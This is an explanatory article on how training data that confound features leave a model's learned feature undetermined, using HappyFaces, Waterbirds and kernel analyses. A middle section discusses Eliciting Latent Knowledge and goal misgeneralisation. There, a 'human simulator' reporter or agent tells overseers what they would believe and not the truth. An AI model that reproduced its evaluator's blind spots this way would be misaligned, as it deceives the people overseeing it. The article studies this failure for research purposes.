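# Learning the intended feature when training data confound several features

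## What it means for training data to confound features

In supervised learning, a program learns to label inputs from examples that people have already labelled. It relies on features, which are properties of the input that help to predict the label, such as the shape of a mouth in a photograph or a particular word in a review. A training set confounds two features when they predict the labels equally well, so that the program can fit all the examples by relying on either one. The designer usually intends the program to use one of the two, but the labels don't show which, so the program may rely on the other.

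HappyFaces, an image dataset that the company Aligned AI built to study this problem, is a simple example. Every picture shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled part of the data, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face carries the word SAD. Suppose someone trains a classifier on these pictures and then gives it a smiling face marked SAD. The correct output is "happy" if the designer wanted an emotion classifier, but "sad" if the designer wanted a program that reads text. Both programs are useful, and every labelled picture is consistent with both.

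Two features with two values each make four combinations:

| | Word HAPPY | Word SAD |
|---|---|---|
| **Smiling face** | Training examples, labelled "happy" | No labelled examples. Expression gives "happy", text gives "sad" |
| **Unsmiling face** | No labelled examples. Expression gives "sad", text gives "happy" | Training examples, labelled "sad" |

The labelled data fill the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The other two cells hold the conflict examples, inputs for which the candidate features give different labels. The mix rate is the share of conflict examples in a set of data, so it is zero for the labelled part of HappyFaces. The dataset also includes unlabelled pictures from all four cells, whose mix rate the experimenter can vary, and a validation set split evenly across the cells. A method must produce two classifiers, one for expression and one for text, without information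 about which cell each unlabelled picture came from.

The intended feature, which some papers call the core feature, is the one the designer wants the learner to rely on. Any other feature that predicts the training labels is an unintended feature, also called a "spurious feature" or "shortcut feature". *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation between an attribute *a* and a label *y* by the inequality P(Y = *y* | A = *a*) ≠ P(Y = *y*), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Both a smile and the written word satisfy this inequality for the label "happy", so identifying the unintended feature also requires knowing what the classifier is for.

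*UNMASK* points out that a trained model may use only some of the correlated attributes in its training data. Two quantities help explain which ones. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training label. Availability is how easily a learner can extract and use the feature, regardless of its predictivity. In HappyFaces, the expression and the word are equally predictive, so a network that consistently follows the word shows a feature preference, a tendency that comes from the learner rather than the labels.

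### Complete and partial correlation

In HappyFaces, the two features agree on every labelled example, so they are completely correlated. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong et al., 2025) defines this formally. Let C₁(*x*) and C₂(*x*) be the labels that two human concepts assign to an input *x*. The correlation is complete when the Pearson correlation between C₁(*x*) and C₂(*x*) is 1 on the labelled training distribution. It is below 1 on the data the model meets afterwards, where the mix rate is the probability that the concepts disagree, *r* = P(C₁(*x*) ≠ C₂(*x*)). If each concept splits the inputs evenly between the two labels, the correlation is 1 − 2*r*, so the concepts are uncorrelated at a mix rate of 50% and always disagree at 100%.

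Text data can also confound features. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trains on restaurant reviews filtered to keep only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that do not. A model can fit these 4,038 reviews by judging their sentiment or by checking whether they mention the ambiance. The paper sets aside 4,279 counterexamples for testing, more than the number of training reviews, so the correlation comes mostly from the filter, not from how people write about restaurants.

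Partially correlated features agree on most labelled examples and disagree on a few. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built from two photograph collections for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background of either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or a landbird (all other species). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land, while the remaining 5% of each appear on the other background.

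There are 4,795 training pictures. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, put the share of landbirds at 77%, which allows a rough count for each cell (the 56 is exact, the rest is arithmetic from the percentages):

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | about 3,500 | about 185 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | about 1,050 |

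In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type appear on each background.

Because of the roughly 240 conflict examples, background predicts only 95% of the training labels while bird type predicts all of them, so the intended feature has the higher predictivity. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats a perfectly informative core feature and an imperfectly informative spurious one as one of the canonical setups, in which a learner can use the conflict examples to avoid the spurious feature. Deleting those examples makes the correlation complete and leaves the learner without that evidence. The resulting dataset, Waterbirds-CC, is one of those on which Daniels and colleagues test their method.

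Results on one kind of data don't automatically carry over to the other. A method that finds the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds and gives them more weight may do well there, but HappyFaces has no exceptions to find. Daniels and colleagues observe that most existing work on spurious correlations relies on labelled exceptions in this way.

Both datasets are artificial, and whoever drew the grid already knew the two features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which tests large models that take both images and text, calls tasks like Waterbirds contrived because their correlations come from unrepresentative training data. Such models learn from web-scale data, where annotating every candidate feature is impractical. A real training set may confound dozens of features that nobody has listed. I think the two-by-two grid is still the right place to start, but only because it shows exactly which examples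 are missing.

### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the learned feature

Experimenters usually split the collected examples at random, train the model on one part, and measure its accuracy on the held-out part. A random split gives both parts the same mix rate. If the training pictures all lie on the diagonal, so do the test pictures, and a text classifier and an emotion classifier both score 100%.

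Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects to other positions, because it had learned to classify by location.

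In a task with two labels, if the intended feature always gives the right label, a rule that uses only the unintended feature is right when the two features agree and wrong when they conflict. Its accuracy is therefore one minus the mix rate. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) states the two extremes for its own mathematical model, in which the purely spurious rule has an accuracy of 1 on the majority examples and 0 on the minority. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on data with the composition of the Waterbirds training set. On the balanced test set it would score 50%, the same as chance.

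Real networks fall between the two rules. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image network on Waterbirds with the usual method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises average error on the training set. They report average accuracy, with each cell weighted by its share of the training data, and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the cell where the network does worst. After one pass through the training pictures, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group, very close to the pure background rule. After 300 passes it scored 97.3% and 60.0%. By then it classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it still often failed on new pictures from the worst cell.

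The average hides this because the cells differ so much in size. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy.

A distribution shift, meaning a change between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on, exposes the problem when it raises the mix rate, but many shifts don't raise it. A test set can reveal reliance on a feature only if it separates that feature from the intended one. For example, darker photographs of smiling faces marked HAPPY are still on the diagonal. In the stars-and-moons task, Geirhos and colleagues note that varying the size of the objects makes the rule that counts white pixels fail, but leaves location as useful as before.

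Outside the laboratory, the shift often occurs when a model is used in a new place. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan. It could then make reasonably good predictions from how common pneumonia was at that hospital, with little information about the lungs.

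### Noisy labels, overfitting and lack of ability

Confounded features are easy to mistake for other problems that produce wrong outputs, such as label noise. Every label in HappyFaces is correct under either reading of the task, so relabelling the pictures more carefully would change nothing. More data of the same kind would help average out random labelling mistakes, but it would not add any conflict examples to HappyFaces. The theoretical analysis in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), which concerns a strong model that learns from a weaker one, gives noisy labels and spurious correlations separate terms in the error.

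Partial correlation is harder to distinguish from labelling error. Daniels and colleagues remark that when two concepts are incompletely correlated, the labels for one look like biased labels for the other. For a classifier that relies on background, the 240 conflict pictures in Waterbirds are mislabelled. A designer who removed them as errors would delete the only evidence in favour of the intended feature.

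An overfitted model has learned quirks of its particular training examples, so it does badly on new examples from the same source and its held-out accuracy is low. In the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut is a rule that does well on those held-out examples but fails on data of a different composition.

A network that gives a wrong output on a conflict example may still be able to use the intended feature. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same architecture for a single pass through the Waterbirds pictures, first with the ordinary objective and then with one that uses each picture's cell label to minimise error in the worst cell. Accuracy in the worst cell was 6.7% with the ordinary objective and 86.0% with the other. The network could tell the birds apart, but the ordinary objective did not penalise errors in the worst cell enough to make it do so.

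*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem, "structural" failures, in which the unintended feature carries information that the intended one lacks. Its example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they judge cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show. If so, the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the ink, and a remedy that stops the classifier using it lowers accuracy there. In HappyFaces, a remedy need not lower accuracy on the labelled data, because the emotion classifier fits that data as well as the text classifier does.

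### Where the question arose

Researchers in both machine learning and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have encountered this problem. In machine learning, Geirhos and colleagues grouped scattered findings under the name "shortcut learning", and D'Amour and colleagues used "underspecification" for training procedures that can return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. Alignment researchers found the same ambiguity in goals. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system pursues the wrong goal in new situations, after training in which the wrong goal and the right one required the same behaviour. Concept extrapolation, the research programme that Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI discusses in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), aims to extend a concept correctly from the narrow data that defined it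 to data where its correlates no longer occur together.

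## Why correct labels do not settle which feature is learned

Training adjusts a model according to how well its outputs match the labels. Suppose that two rules, *f* and *g*, give the same output on every training input. The training loss is the average error over the examples:

L(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far an output is from its label. Every term of the sum is the same for *f* and *g*, so L(*f*) = L(*g*). This holds for any measure of error that depends only on the outputs. Adding any number of examples from the cells where the rules agree, such as smiling faces marked HAPPY, changes both sums by the same amount.

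In HappyFaces the tie involves more than two rules. The labels fix the output in two cells of the grid and leave the other two open, so four rules fit perfectly:

| Rule | Smiling face, word SAD | Unsmiling face, word HAPPY |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the expression | happy | sad |
| Follow the word | sad | happy |
| "Happy" if either feature is happy | happy | happy |
| "Happy" only if both are | sad | sad |

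The number of rules that fit the labels grows quickly as features are added. If the pictures also had a coloured border that always matched the label, the grid would have eight cells. The labels would fill two of them, leaving six empty, so 2⁶ = 64 rules would fit.

Someone might start out believing, at odds of three to one, that the designer meant expression and not text. If the two agree in every picture, the labels are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds are still three to one after any number of pictures. Settling the question requires information other than the labels.

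The argument holds exactly only when the features are completely correlated. In a dataset like Waterbirds, the few pictures in which the bird and background conflict weakly favour the intended feature.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Ties like this occur in models much simpler than a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Case counts from those weeks determine this difference but not β and *D* separately. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with *D* = 2. In the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, but under 5% in the second.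 In the paper's simulations, forecasts fitted the early data identically but differed by orders of magnitude at the peak, and the starting value of *D* in the fitting procedure determined which forecast it produced. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other data, such as measurements of how the virus develops in patients.

Nobody can list all the equally good solutions for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They trained the same network on the same data many times, changing only small things, usually the random seed, which determines choices such as the initial weights. They checked that the copies had nearly the same held-out accuracy, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to show how a model behaves outside its training distribution.

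Some of the results are below. ResNet-50 and BiT are image classifiers, tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and on corrupted versions of it. BERT is a language model.

| Task | Copies | Held-out score | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% (standard deviation 0.1 points) | Pixelated images: 19.7% (2.4 points) |
| Image classification, BiT | 30 | 86.2% (0.1 points) | Altered contrast: 46.2% (1.9 points) |
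| Sentence similarity, BERT | 100 | Correlation with human scores: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender statistics: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pronoun resolution, BERT | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation with gender statistics: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The BERT results come closest to a case of confounded features. In the pronoun task, a model must identify the person that "he" or "she" refers to. The test sentences contain enough linguistic information to do this, but a model can also guess from the gender it associates with a profession. The last column measures how closely those associations follow the actual share of women in each job in the United States. Accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted this reliance (a rank correlation of 0.08), so a developer who picked the most accurate copy would have learned almost nothing about which feature it used.

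A model can rely on a feature it doesn't need, as happened when models were trained to predict acute kidney injury from patient records. The records contain test results, which reflect the patient's physiology, but they also show when staff ordered the tests and which ones they ordered together. Staff test more often when a patient needs close monitoring. Fifteen versions of the model, differing in seed and type of recurrent unit, had similar held-out scores. When the experimenters shifted the recorded times and removed tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions. In a preliminary check, a model trained without timestamps did just as well on held-out data, so the models could use the timing in the original records but didn't need it.

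If copies trained from different seeds behave differently, the training data left the choice of feature open, but similar behavior doesn't show that the data settled it, because the copies may all have learned the same unintended feature. A network with a strong tendency to read text, for example, would presumably do so on HappyFaces from every seed. The spread between seeds also varied a lot across stress tests. For ResNet-50 it was only 0.3 points on brightened images and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. So even when several features fit the training labels equally well, networks are more likely to learn some than others.

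*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) finds a similar dependence on the seed in Pythia, a family of language models. Pythia has ten public versions at each of two sizes, and versions of the same size differ only in the seed used for pretraining (the initial training on general text). The experimenters taught each version facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts about a person. The questions were about people whose facts the model had learned only separately. After the same fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. This is less direct evidence than the BERT results, because a low score may mean that a model can't combine the facts rather than that it prefers another rule.

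### When the unintended feature is the labeller's own judgement

A person can show which feature is intended in HappyFaces by labelling a few smiling faces marked SAD. Labelling more examples doesn't work when the unintended feature is what the labeller believes.

Suppose a model learns to tell correct code from incorrect code, using snippets that a human engineer has labelled. The snippets are simple and all the engineer's labels are right. "Is correct" and "the engineer would judge it correct" are then completely correlated:

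| | Engineer judges it correct | Engineer judges it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is correct** | Training examples | No examples: sound code that looks wrong |
| **Code is incorrect** | No examples: bugs too subtle to notice | Training examples |

If the developers filled the bottom-left cell by adding snippets with subtle bugs, the engineer would label those snippets "correct", because the cell consists of exactly the bugs that the engineer misses. The new examples would separate the two features but teach the model the unintended one.

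*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops the same problem in a thought experiment about a vault. An AI system protects a diamond by operating machinery that people can't follow in detail. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out plans whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. So the designers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

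People can train the reporter only on situations they understand, and at least two reporters would do perfectly on those. The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the forecast video would conclude and gives that as its answer. They agree whenever that person would be right, so they have "identical loss". But after a theft that leaves no trace on camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator that it is still there.

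Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so gets a lower loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, since even then the two get the same loss, which is already enough of a problem.

### The argument as a set of theorems

Both claims also hold as theorems about agents. An agent is anything that responds to a situation with a policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations. It is robustly capable on a set of situations if its policy is optimal, by some objective, in all of them. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity when two objectives have exactly the same optimal policies in all the training situations. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent is optimal by the intended objective in training, but in new situations is optimal by a different objective and does very badly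 by the intended one. An agent that just becomes incompetent in a new situation doesn't count, because that is a failure of capability.

The basic lemma concerns an intended objective *U* and another objective *V*. Suppose the training environment is ambiguous between them, so the best policies for *V* in training are also best for *U*. Suppose also that in some new situation every policy that is best for *V* is very poor for *U*. Then a training procedure that may return any agent that is optimal in training may return one that misgeneralises. An agent that pursues *V* optimally everywhere is an example. It is optimal for *U* in training, so the procedure may return it, but in the new situation it follows a policy that is very poor for *U*.

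The next result applies the lemma to honesty. An answer is honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. During training, an evaluator rewards the agent for matching the evaluator's best judgement. Suppose the evaluator is right in every training situation but wrong in at least one situation outside training. "Give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" then have the same optimal policies in training but different ones elsewhere. A procedure that does not distinguish between agents that are optimal in training may therefore return an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would. If the evaluator is a person, the agent is called a human simulator. In the code example, a human simulator would approve every bug the engineer would miss.

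If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, dishonesty is certain, not just possible. A mistake is learnable when the agent's best guess about the truth, given its observations, differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Suppose the engineer overlooks 90% of a certain type of timing bug. On snippets with that bug, "correct" is rewarded nine times out of ten and "incorrect" only once. Every optimal agent therefore answers "correct", including any capable enough to have worked out that the code is faulty. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because if the engineer mislabels one snippet in ten at random, the true answer is still the best prediction of every label.

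This proof works only if the agent knows the truth in such cases. It relies on an earlier theorem that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that stays close to optimal under many changes to the environment must have an accurate model of how that environment works. One condition is that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward, so the proof doesn't cover an agent whose answers change something else that later affects its reward.

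### How much the theorems establish

These results limit what developers can guarantee from good behaviour in training, but they do not predict what training will produce or prove that feedback on behaviour can't produce an honest agent. The lemma assumes that training may return any agent that is optimal in training, so to conclude that it may return a bad one, it is enough to show that at least one of those agents is bad. The "may" has no probability attached, and the conclusion would hold even if training returned a bad agent only once in a billion runs. Indifference also depends partly on what the developers know, since a procedure counts as indifferent between two agents if, for all they know, it could return either.

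The theorem on learnable mistakes doesn't assume indifference, so its conclusion is harder to avoid, but its proof covers only the training situations. An agent could copy the engineer's blind spot for timing bugs and answer truthfully about everything else. The theorem also requires exact optimality, and a model that matches 98% of its labels could easily fail to learn a pattern of mistakes that affects one snippet in a thousand.

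Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own argument. Their method is a game in which one player proposes a training strategy and the other describes any coherent scenario in which it fails, however unlikely. They want strategies that work in the worst case because a method that works for today's systems might stop working with little warning as systems become more capable. They also find it plausible at first sight that the reporter would generalise honestly, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. The disagreement is about which feature actual learners tend to learn, and how strong that tendency is.

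### What could break the tie

Networks learn some features more readily than others, and this bias decides which feature a network learns when the labels don't. A designer could try to control the bias, for instance by penalising complicated reporters, but this penalty favours the human simulator once the predictor's concepts are far enough from human ones. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but the size of that model is fixed. The direct translator only needs to locate each human concept inside the predictor, but the translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that models the world in terms of fields, from which a translator would have to recover atoms, then molecules, then solid objects, before it could count the people in a room.

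"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats penalising computation time as more promising. The direct translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do a second round of inference from the video. The penalty works only if the training questions are hard enough that this second round takes a lot of computation, and the paper leaves open whether someone could design such a dataset.

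Averaging over many trained copies is a less promising solution, though it is a popular way to raise held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if some of the equally accurate models generalise badly, the average of all of them may not do better on a stress test than one carefully chosen model.

Data from the missing cells would remove the tie directly. In HappyFaces, correctly labelled pictures from the two empty cells rule out three of the four rules in the table above. When the unintended feature is human judgement, the labels have to come from someone who knows more than the person the model might be simulating. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software weaknesses and the watchers think only of others, a reporter that simulates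 the watchers gets the label wrong. A reporter that simulates a more careful watcher, who checks all hundred, still gets it right. Giving the operator AI assistance makes correct labels available for more situations, but a reporter that simulates a human with the same assistance gets those right too. Each improvement rules out one simulator and leaves a better-informed one. This still helps in practice, because the remaining simulator goes wrong in fewer situations, but it never gives the worst-case guarantee that Christiano and colleagues want.

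The designer can also supply information about intent that isn't in the labels. D'Amour and colleagues note that extra criteria for choosing among the equally accurate models resolve the ambiguity by definition, and they suggest expressing these criteria through causal diagrams and explanations. Removing the timestamps from the kidney model is a crude way of applying such a criterion. Someone who knew that ward routines vary between hospitals decided that the model shouldn't use those routines. The criteria have to be specific to each application, and somebody has to know which feature to exclude. In the code example, the developers know which feature they don't want, but they can't delete the engineer's judgement from the input, because a model can reconstruct it from the code.

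Access to a model's internals could let us distinguish rules that behave identically in training. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is based on the observation that a human simulator must contain something like a model of human reasoning. A second model could read the reporter's activations and try to predict what people will believe. If the activations help a lot, the reporter is suspect. But people are often right, so an honest reporter's activations would also help with that prediction.

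Christiano and colleagues also consider comparing the reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose tampering occurs in two almost identical situations but is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case is probably simulating a human. Their counterexample is a reporter that computes which answers would look consistent and gives those.

The Pythia experiments made more modest use of internals, training a seed that generalised poorly to imitate the internal representations of one that generalised well. Its accuracy on the combined questions rose from 0.222 to 0.403. Training it instead to stay close to its own original representations at the same layer gave only 0.256. This shows that intervening on a model's internals can change how it generalises, but the method requires another model that already generalises well, and it doesn't identify which feature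 a model uses.

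## What makes a network prefer one feature over another

When several features fit the labels equally well, which one a model prefers depends on how each feature appears in the input and how training changes the weights. Even a model with only two weights has such a preference, as an invented example illustrates.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first carries the unintended feature at scale 2, and the second carries the intended feature at scale 1. There are two training examples, (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. The model is linear: it outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the sign of the output is its answer. Both examples put the same condition on the weights, 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy it. Here are three of them, with their outputs on the conflict input (2, −1), for which the intended feature gives −1:

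| Weights | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (2, −1) | Feature followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | Intended only |
| (0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0.6 | Mostly unintended |
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 | Unintended only |

Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero ends at (0.4, 0.2). Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and both inputs are multiples of (2, 1), so the first weight is always twice the second. The only perfect fit with that property is (0.4, 0.2), which is also the perfect fit with the smallest norm, meaning the one closest to zero. With a squared-error loss of ½ Σ(*y* − output)² and a step size of 0.05, the weights move from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.1), then (0.3, 0.15), then (0.35, 0.175), and the error halves at each step.

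On the training input (2, 1), the unintended feature contributes 0.8 to the output and the intended one 0.2. The ratio is four to one, although the scales differ only by a factor of two, because the larger feature has both a larger weight and a larger value. If the unintended feature has scale *a* and the intended one stays at 1, the output on the conflict input is (*a*² − 1)/(*a*² + 1), which changes sign at *a* = 1. If the unintended feature were half the size of the intended one, the same model would follow the intended feature.

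The result also depends on the starting point. A model that starts at (0, 1) already has zero error, so training leaves it there.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature's availability depends partly on its scale. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built synthetic datasets in which they could set availability and predictivity separately. For each example, they picked a label *y*, either +1 or −1, then drew two hidden values, *z*ₛ for the shortcut feature and *z*꜀ for the core feature, from a Gaussian distribution with means *y*μₛ and *y*μ꜀, variances of 1 and, in the main experiments, a covariance of 0.6. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, ρ = P(*y* = sign(*z*)). It is controlled by μ, with μ = 1.28 giving 90% and μ = 1.04 giving 85%.

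The network doesn't receive *z*ₛ and *z*꜀ directly. Each is multiplied by a random direction **u** of length 1 and an amplification factor α, and the sum is an input of 100 numbers:

**x** = αₛ *z*ₛ **u**ₛ + α꜀ *z*꜀ **u**꜀

Amplification can represent a feature that has a large range or that occurs many times in the input, as the background does in a photograph. A second control, nesting, passes a feature through a random network of one or more layers before adding it to the input. More layers make the feature's original value harder to recover.

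Because both features are noisy, even the best possible classifier uses both. With a core feature at 90% and a shortcut at 85%, the best linear rule gives the core value about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut value. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how far a network departs from that rule. They ask the network to classify *n* = 900 points, spread evenly over the possible values of *z*ₛ and *z*꜀, and compute

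reliance = (2/*n*) ( |Σ *ŷ*ᵢ sign(*z*ₛ,ᵢ)| − |Σ *ŷ*ᵢ sign(*z*꜀,ᵢ)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

If the network's answer *ŷ* is either 0 or 1, reliance is +1 for a network that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally.

The core feature had a predictivity of 90% throughout. The other settings and results were:

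| What varied | Network | Other settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification ratio αₛ/α꜀ and shortcut predictivity | 8 layers of 128 ReLU units | Shortcut predictivity up to 90% | At equal predictivity, the network preferred the amplified feature. With enough amplification, it preferred a less predictive one |
| Depth and width | ReLU networks | Shortcut 85%, ratio 64 | Bias grew with depth |
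| Activation function | 2 layers of 128 units | Shortcut 90%, ratio 32 | ReLU and tanh units gave more bias than linear ones |
| Nesting of the core feature | 8 layers of 128 ReLU units | Equal amplification | The network preferred the less deeply nested feature |
| Size of a coloured object | ResNet-18, on images | Circle carries the shortcut, square the core feature | The network preferred the larger object, even when it was less predictive |

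(A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A linear unit outputs its input unchanged.)

Natural images gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which bird type predicted 99% of the labels, and varied how well the background predicted them. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would for the best classifier. This shows only that predictivity doesn't explain the preference. They also enlarged the bird, deleted patches of background or turned the background grey, and each change made the networks classify more of the conflict pictures by the bird. Because the labels stayed the same, this is better evidence that availability matters.

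### Why the linear networks showed little bias

Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks had almost no shortcut bias, even when the shortcut was heavily amplified, whereas the linear model in the worked example followed the larger feature. The results differ because the two features in the worked example never disagree, so many rules fit perfectly and the scale of the features helps to select one. In Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data, each feature is wrong on at least 10% of the examples, and the two are not always wrong on the same ones, so 3,200 training examples are enough to leave a single best linear rule.

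Amplifying the shortcut can't change this rule's classifications, because if the shortcut becomes 64 times larger, the best rule divides its weight by 64. The scale affects only how quickly gradient descent reaches the best rule. In the worked example, a single correctly labelled conflict example would leave (0, 1) as the only perfect fit.

A nonlinear network can fit the same 3,200 examples with many different functions, which probably explains why scale matters again when the units are ReLU or tanh. Even when features are only partially correlated, a sufficiently flexible network can fit the training data using different features.

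### The kernel account

The neural tangent kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) measures how much a small training step on *x*′ changes the output on *x*. For a linear model, it is the inner product of the two inputs. In the worked example, the inner product of the training input (2, 1) with itself is 5, and its inner product with the conflict input (2, −1) is 4 − 1 = 3. Each training step therefore raises the output on the conflict input by 3/5 as much as the output on the training input. When the output on the training input reaches 1, the output on the conflict input is 0.6.

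The kernel of a very wide nonlinear network hardly changes during training, so the same reasoning applies to it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use a standard result for networks that start with zero output and are trained with squared error. The kernel values for all pairs of training inputs form a matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of outputs over the training set, and the network learns each pattern independently of the others. The error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate and *t* the training time. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue reaches the same relative error in a tenth of the time.

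Hermann and colleagues use the kernel to compare the two features in a network with one hidden ReLU layer. They rescale each feature slightly and examine how the shape of the learned function responds. By this measure the network is more sensitive to the shortcut exactly when

αₛ μₛ > α꜀ μ꜀

So availability and predictivity trade off, and when two features are equally predictive, the network is always biased toward the more amplified one. With the core feature at 90% predictivity and the shortcut at 85%, an amplification ratio of about 1.24 is enough to bias the network toward the shortcut. This result shouldn't be taken as a forecast for real networks, because the derivation assumes a very wide network and tightly clustered data, and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The two features also differ only in the ninth derivative of the measure, which gives the direction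 of the bias but little information about its size.

For linear networks the same measure is always zero, which Hermann and colleagues interpret as an absence of availability bias. But when the cluster centres are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the function in their theorem is proportional to 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, as in the worked example, and it follows the unintended feature on the conflict input. The measure does not detect this because rescaling a feature changes only the overall size of a linear network's function. The experiments are better evidence that linear networks are nearly unbiased, but they cover only partial correlation.

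### Preference from unequal numbers of examples

Lim and colleagues study a different source of preference, the number of examples that contain each feature. They treat the training set as a mixture of clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. For a linear network, the directions of large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster *k* has magnitude

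|*w*ₖ| = πₖ *m*ₖ / (*v* + πₖ *m*ₖ²)

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, *m*ₖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and *v* is the average variance within clusters.

For example, if each label has a majority cluster with 47.5% of the data and a minority cluster with 2.5%, all with *m* = 1 and *v* = 0.05, the weights are 0.90 and 0.33. The network would classify about 99.8% of new majority examples correctly, but only about 86% of new minority ones. If the clusters had no variance, all the weights would be 1 and the imbalance would have no effect. This is a simple version of the gap between training and test accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues found on Waterbirds.

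These linear networks are biased in a different sense from Hermann and colleagues'. The uneven weights are the best linear fit to the training distribution, so they would not count as bias under a measure that subtracts the best classifier's reliance on each feature. The weights are still a problem for a designer who expects the mix rate to rise.

Earlier work put much of the blame on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing outputs further from the decision boundary even after the network classifies every example correctly. Lim and colleagues show that a strong penalty on large outputs only brings a linear network to the same balance as squared error, which still favours the large clusters.

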